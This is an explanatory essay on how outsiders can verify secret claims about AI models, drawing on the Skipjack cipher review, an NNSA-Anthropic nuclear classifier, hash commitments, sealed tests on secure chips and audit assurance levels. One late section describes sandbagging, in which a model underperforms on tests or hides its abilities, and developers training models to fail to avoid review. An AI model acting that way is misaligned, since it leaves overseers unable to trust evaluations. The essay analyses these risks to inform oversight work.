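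Supporters of disclosure have the opposite worry, that the laws rely too much on trusting developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and officials verify their claims. It argues that officials can't wait for complete evidence of a danger and that SB 53 will produce more evidence. But it also says that California must get enough information about serious incidents and needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models. One author has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. That is some reason for caution about the report's case for trusting companies, but it gives its criticisms more weight.

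The main weakness is verification. In California, the company chooses the tests, summarises the results and makes the first decision about what to redact. Publishing more summaries would give outsiders more claims to compare, but they would still need to see the underlying results or test the model to check whether those claims are true.

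## Ways to check a claim without publishing the secret

The simplest way to check a secret claim is to have a few trusted people read the evidence and publish their verdict. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this for the NSA's phone records program. Newer methods use mathematics or special computer chips to keep the secret even from the person checking the claim. These methods can answer a narrow question reliably, but people may mistake the result for the answer to a broader one.

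### Five experts and the Skipjack cipher

In April 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip called Clipper, which would protect phone calls from eavesdroppers but let police with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed and classified Skipjack, the cipher the chip would use to scramble calls with a secret key. Cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after many outsiders have tried and failed to break it, so the government promised to show Skipjack to respected experts who would report publicly.

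The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, invited 11 experts to review the Skipjack cipher. They had to obtain security clearances and agree not to reveal how the cipher worked when discussing their findings. Six declined. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993), by Brickell, Denning and colleagues, reports the conclusions of the other five. They first met for three days in June, when Skipjack's designer explained every feature and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described its attempts to break the cipher. They then worked separately until a second three-day meeting in July. During that time, Dorothy Denning ran tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff. The five finished the report on 28 July, a little over five weeks after they first met.

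The reviewers first considered an attacker who tries every possible key. Skipjack's key had 80 bits and the key of DES, the standard civilian cipher, had 56, so Skipjack had 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, 24 halvings, or 36 years, would bring the cost of breaking Skipjack down to what breaking DES cost in 1993. The reviewers also found no significant risk that anyone would discover a shortcut, and said Skipjack would be just as strong if its design were public. The government kept the design secret because publishing it would reveal classified techniques and let people build devices that used the cipher without giving police access.

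The reviewers admitted that a full evaluation would have taken many years, so they concentrated on reviewing the one the NSA had done. One reviewer, David Maher, had a conflict of interest because he worked for AT&T, which was putting the chip into a telephone device. The reviewers also put off judging the rest of the system, parts of which the government was still designing.

The flaw that embarrassed the government was in the rest of the system. To give police access, each chip sent a 128-bit block of data at the start of a call. The block contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number the receiving chip used to check that the block was genuine. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call without a valid block, but it could not check the serial number or the encrypted key directly.

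Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls how he got round this check in 1994 while working at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a random block will pass the check about once in 65,536 tries. A caller could test random blocks on his own chip until one passed, then send that block instead of the real one. The other chip would accept the call and Skipjack would encrypt it, but the police would find no usable key.

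Blaze did this without seeing the classified design. The NSA had given him a sample encryption card and agreed that he could publish what he found. After the New York Times ran the story on its front page, NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective of secure communication that police could still tap. This was true for people who used the chip as intended, but criminals had reason to avoid doing so. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware and a database of keys that would have attracted thieves.

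The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues dated their first notes on it the next day (*Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998). By 2 July they had broken a version that lacked just three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which are simple steps for combining bits, using an attack that a personal computer could run in seconds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes a different attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. It was slightly faster than trying every key, but it did not work directly on all 32 rounds.

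The five reviewers' conclusion about the cipher therefore still held after publication. But the cipher had a thin safety margin, which outsiders discovered in about a week and the reviewers had not reported. The 31-round attack used a technique that cryptographers developed after the review, so it would be unfair to blame the reviewers for missing it. The comparison mainly shows how much a review can miss when it is limited to a few people with little time. It also shows why a verdict should state which parts of a system the reviewers examined, since readers could easily have taken "experts approved Skipjack" to mean "experts approved Clipper".

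### Sharing what to look for in nuclear conversations

The Skipjack reviewers only had to publish a conclusion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, wanted Anthropic to act on secret knowledge that the agency could not share. The company needed to recognise when someone was using Claude to develop a nuclear weapon, but a full explanation of the warning signs might have helped a bomb-maker.

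NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude and drew up a list of signs of worrying conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level the company could see. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that separates potentially dangerous conversations from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

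They also needed a way to test the classifier without giving users' conversations to the government or nuclear secrets to the company. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. They used the agency's comments to improve the classifier and repeated the process.

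The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of making no mistakes on 80 of them, but it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 such conversations.

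In Anthropic's trial on real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system cleared them after looking at several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not publish an error rate for real use.

This method lets officials pass on useful knowledge while keeping its source secret, and it is mature enough for Anthropic to have used it on live traffic. But the NNSA supplied the warning signs, provided examples for the test and checked the answers. If it overlooked a dangerous kind of question, the test probably didn't cover it either. The figures also describe only the filter, not how much Claude could help someone build a bomb, which the NNSA investigated in its red-teaming.

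### A fingerprint now and the finding later

A company that discovers a flaw in widely used software should keep the details secret until someone repairs it. If the company wants to announce the discovery immediately, a hash commitment lets it prove later that it had the details at the time. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or to make two files with the same fingerprint.

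The procedure has four steps:

1. The company describes the flaw in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's fingerprint and publishes only that.
3. After the repair, it publishes the file, including the random number.
4. Anyone can compute the file's fingerprint and check that it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Suppose the file contained only the program file and line number of the flaw, and there were 10,000 program files with 1,000 lines each. An attacker could quickly compute the fingerprints of all 10 million possible descriptions and see which one matched. Including a long random number in the file makes the possibilities far too many to try.

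In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues published a fingerprint for a flaw that Mythos had found in a program that separates cloud customers who share a computer. They did not name the program. They promised to replace each fingerprint in their post with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A flaw that Anthropic never reports would therefore have no deadline.

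If the file and fingerprint match, the file existed when the fingerprint appeared and nobody has changed it since. The match doesn't show that the description is true or that a model, rather than a human expert, found the flaw. Someone still has to read the file and test the software. For the cloud program, Carlini and colleagues admitted that Mythos had failed to produce a working exploit.

Anthropic maintains a public ledger that listed 7,349 fingerprints on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The commitment date beside each fingerprint comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published it. A sceptical reader should therefore date a fingerprint by the earliest copy of the ledger that lists it and was saved by an outsider.

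Commitments also allow selective disclosure, because a company could publish many fingerprints and reveal only the files that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries visible in its ledger and marking them as withdrawn. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November. The ledger alone can't show how many of the other candidates were false alarms.

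The six outside security firms that check findings for Anthropic provide better evidence of accuracy. By November they had checked 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% to be real. These firms resemble cleared reviewers, but Anthropic is also their client. Hash functions are a mature technology that anyone can use on an ordinary computer, but finding someone suitable to check the file's contents is difficult.

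### A sealed test on secure hardware

A hash commitment is useful only if the secret can come out eventually. An AI company will probably never want to publish the weights of its best model (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and the NSA will want to keep its test tasks secret for as long as it uses them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to test a model without either side seeing the other's secret.

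It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. A test could work like this:

1. The company and the tester inspect the test program and agree that it will release only a total score.
2. The company supplies the encrypted model and the tester supplies the encrypted tasks. The chip decrypts both inside the protected area.
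3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and the model, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that outsiders can't read. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature.
4. The program runs the tasks and releases the score, perhaps 31 out of 40, with the signed fingerprint.
5. When the company puts a model on sale, a secure chip computes that model's fingerprint too, and an inspector compares the two.

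If the chip is secure, the test shows that the agreed program produced this score with this model. The comparison in step 5 then shows whether customers are using the same model. It can't show how much two models differ, because a tiny correction changes the fingerprint as completely as months of extra training. This limitation matters because developers often modify their models between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-proof record of changes, or repeating the tests on the public version to see whether it performs similarly.

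The two sides also have to agree on how much to release. If the program reported the result of every task and let the company submit as many models as it liked, the company could gradually work out what the tasks involved. Reporting only a total score would reveal much less, but would make a faulty task harder to notice.

This technology was less mature than hash functions when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. The secure mode on Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, worked only on one chip at a time, while the largest models need several. Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. Someone who extracted the private key could forge a signature for a test that never took place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to four years to develop a reliable way to prove that the same model was trained, tested and released.

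In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably get around checks that rely on chips or on monitoring devices attached to them. But they were considering governments determined to cheat on a treaty. A company that invites an auditor to test its model has fewer resources than a state and more to lose if caught tampering with a chip, so imperfect hardware could still be useful for such audits.

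### Comparing warheads without learning their design

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it presents are real warheads, but the country won't let them learn how its warheads work. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

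Their method compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A machine fires neutrons at each, and detectors on the far side count how many get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the warhead's design, so the host country secretly loads each detector with some counts beforehand. It chooses them so that the total for a genuine warhead will be the same at every detector. This is an invented example with three detectors:

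| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead | 200 | 350 | 500 |
| Counts the host secretly loads beforehand | 800 | 650 | 500 |
| Total the inspector sees for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons that pass through a fake | 200 | 600 | 500 |
| Total the inspector sees for the fake | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

Every detector shows 1,000 when the warhead is genuine, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. The fake makes detector B show 250 too many. Because only a mismatch reveals anything, an honest host has no reason to fear the test.

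The host could try to cheat by loading detector B with 400 counts instead of 650, so that the fake also gives 1,000. To prevent this, the host must first prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector then tosses a coin to decide which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object. A host who prepared one set for the warhead and a different one for the fake would escape detection only if the coin matched each set to its intended target. Over ten tests with newly loaded detectors, the chance of escaping every time would be 1 in 1,024.

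Neutron counts also vary by chance. A total that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so an excess of 250 is far too large to be chance. But if the host always loaded exactly 800 counts into detector A, only the warhead's count, which averages 200, would vary, typically by about 14. After enough tests, an inspector could infer the secret number from the unusually small variation. The host therefore has to vary the loaded counts randomly around 800, so that the total varies as much as any other count of 1,000.

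The method shows that two objects affect neutrons in the same way, but not that the reference is a working warhead. A country that supplied a fake reference could therefore pass with any number of identical fakes. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the reference from a randomly chosen missile in service. They would also have to trust the neutron source and detectors. In 2016 researchers successfully tested the idea in a laboratory with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but this was far from a treaty inspection.

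A zero-knowledge check of an AI system would have a similar limit. It could prove that a hidden model matched the one a government had tested, but not that the test was any good. Baker and colleagues write that even when outsiders can verify a model's score, they need a separate analysis to tell whether the rule based on that score addresses the danger.

### Why a correct score can still mislead

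A secure chip can confirm that a test used particular weights, but it can't detect a stronger model that the company did not submit. AISLE's small models performed much better with a tool that searched the code for them, so a product whose weights match the tested model's fingerprint may still be more capable if it has tools that the tested version lacked. An outsider therefore also needs to know what else the company runs and how it connects the model to other software.

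The tester must also draw out what the model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Better instructions, more computing time or extra training on similar tasks could raise the success rate. Scher and Thiergart add that testers may lack the money or access to try these methods, and that someone may discover a better technique after the test.

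Sealed tests can make elicitation harder. If a model gives a surprising answer, a good tester will change the prompt, add a tool or retrain the model. On secure hardware, both sides have to approve the program in advance, and a list of approved changes can't cover everything the tester might want to try. The hardware could in principle allow more flexible testing, but agreeing on the rules would be complicated. Scher and Thiergart suggest the two sides could instead send inspectors to a data centre they both trust, which would give the inspectors more freedom but also more opportunity to steal secrets.

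Finally, a model may perform badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train it to fail to avoid government review, or a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities by itself. A secure chip would not detect this, because it would only report the low score accurately. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testing has adequately drawn out the abilities of sufficiently advanced models.

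These problems mostly affect low scores. If a model solves 31 new hacking tasks in a sealed test with no human help, it can solve at least those 31. If it solves only two, it may be unable to solve the others, or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

Secure tests are therefore better for confirming that a model is capable than that it is safe. In April 2026, a sealed test with fresh tasks could have given the public good evidence for Anthropic's capability claims about Mythos. Such a test would have been much less useful for checking the claim that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", because the result would depend on how hard testers tried to break them.

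### Resident inspectors and graded audits

People inside a company can notice things that a fixed test misses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests stationing full-time auditors in AI organisations to enforce a possible international ban on some research. The precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

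The same arrangement could help check claims about a model. A resident inspector might see engineers routinely giving a model work that it supposedly failed in a test, or using a more capable model that nobody had submitted. Either would be a reason to repeat the test. But an inspector who spends years among the same colleagues may become reluctant to embarrass them. Standards for how thoroughly to test an AI model are also less established than the detailed engineering standards that nuclear inspectors can use to judge a plant. Inspectors can't watch everyone in a large company, so they depend partly on staff telling them where to look.

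Scher suggests requiring an organisation to submit regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions, confirming that it is not doing banned research. Similar statements could confirm that a company had submitted its strongest model and had not trained it to fail. A dishonest company would then have to persuade more people to lie. Scher also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, citing a US financial regulator that gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

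Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower schemes and interviews are relatively simple and need no new technology. These methods can also uncover cheating that no one thought to include in a technical test. But their success depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal those people are, so silence is only weak evidence that a company is honest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes that independent experts examine a company's confidential information and publish their conclusions. The auditors wouldn't need a permanent office in the company. They could interview staff and study a model's internal workings, training and safety decisions. A few of them might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise material that the company could not share directly. The auditors would choose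 how to measure a model's risks, whereas the audit that Illinois will require from 2028 mainly checks compliance.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to include a rating of how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1, the best that auditors currently do, as a minimum for leading developers. At this level, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible and require further research.

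The Skipjack review shows why such a scale would be useful. The five experts saw the complete cipher, but they had only a few weeks and relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own tests. Readers could have learned of those limits from a published assurance level that revealed nothing about the cipher. A published level would also help readers compare an audit in which a company chose the tests with one in which the auditors designed their own.

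An audit can also go out of date quickly. If a company adds a tool or changes a safety classifier, last month's conclusion may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on and to withdraw the finding automatically if any of them changes. They recommend combining occasional detailed audits with continuous monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. A resident inspector could tell the auditors about such changes, so that the company isn't left to decide which ones are worth reporting.

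Several of the report's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they could benefit if companies had to buy more audits. The report does acknowledge the conflict of interest when a company pays its own auditor, and it calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, limits on moving between auditing and industry jobs, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. It also proposes a nonprofit body to supervise auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke a firm's accreditation.
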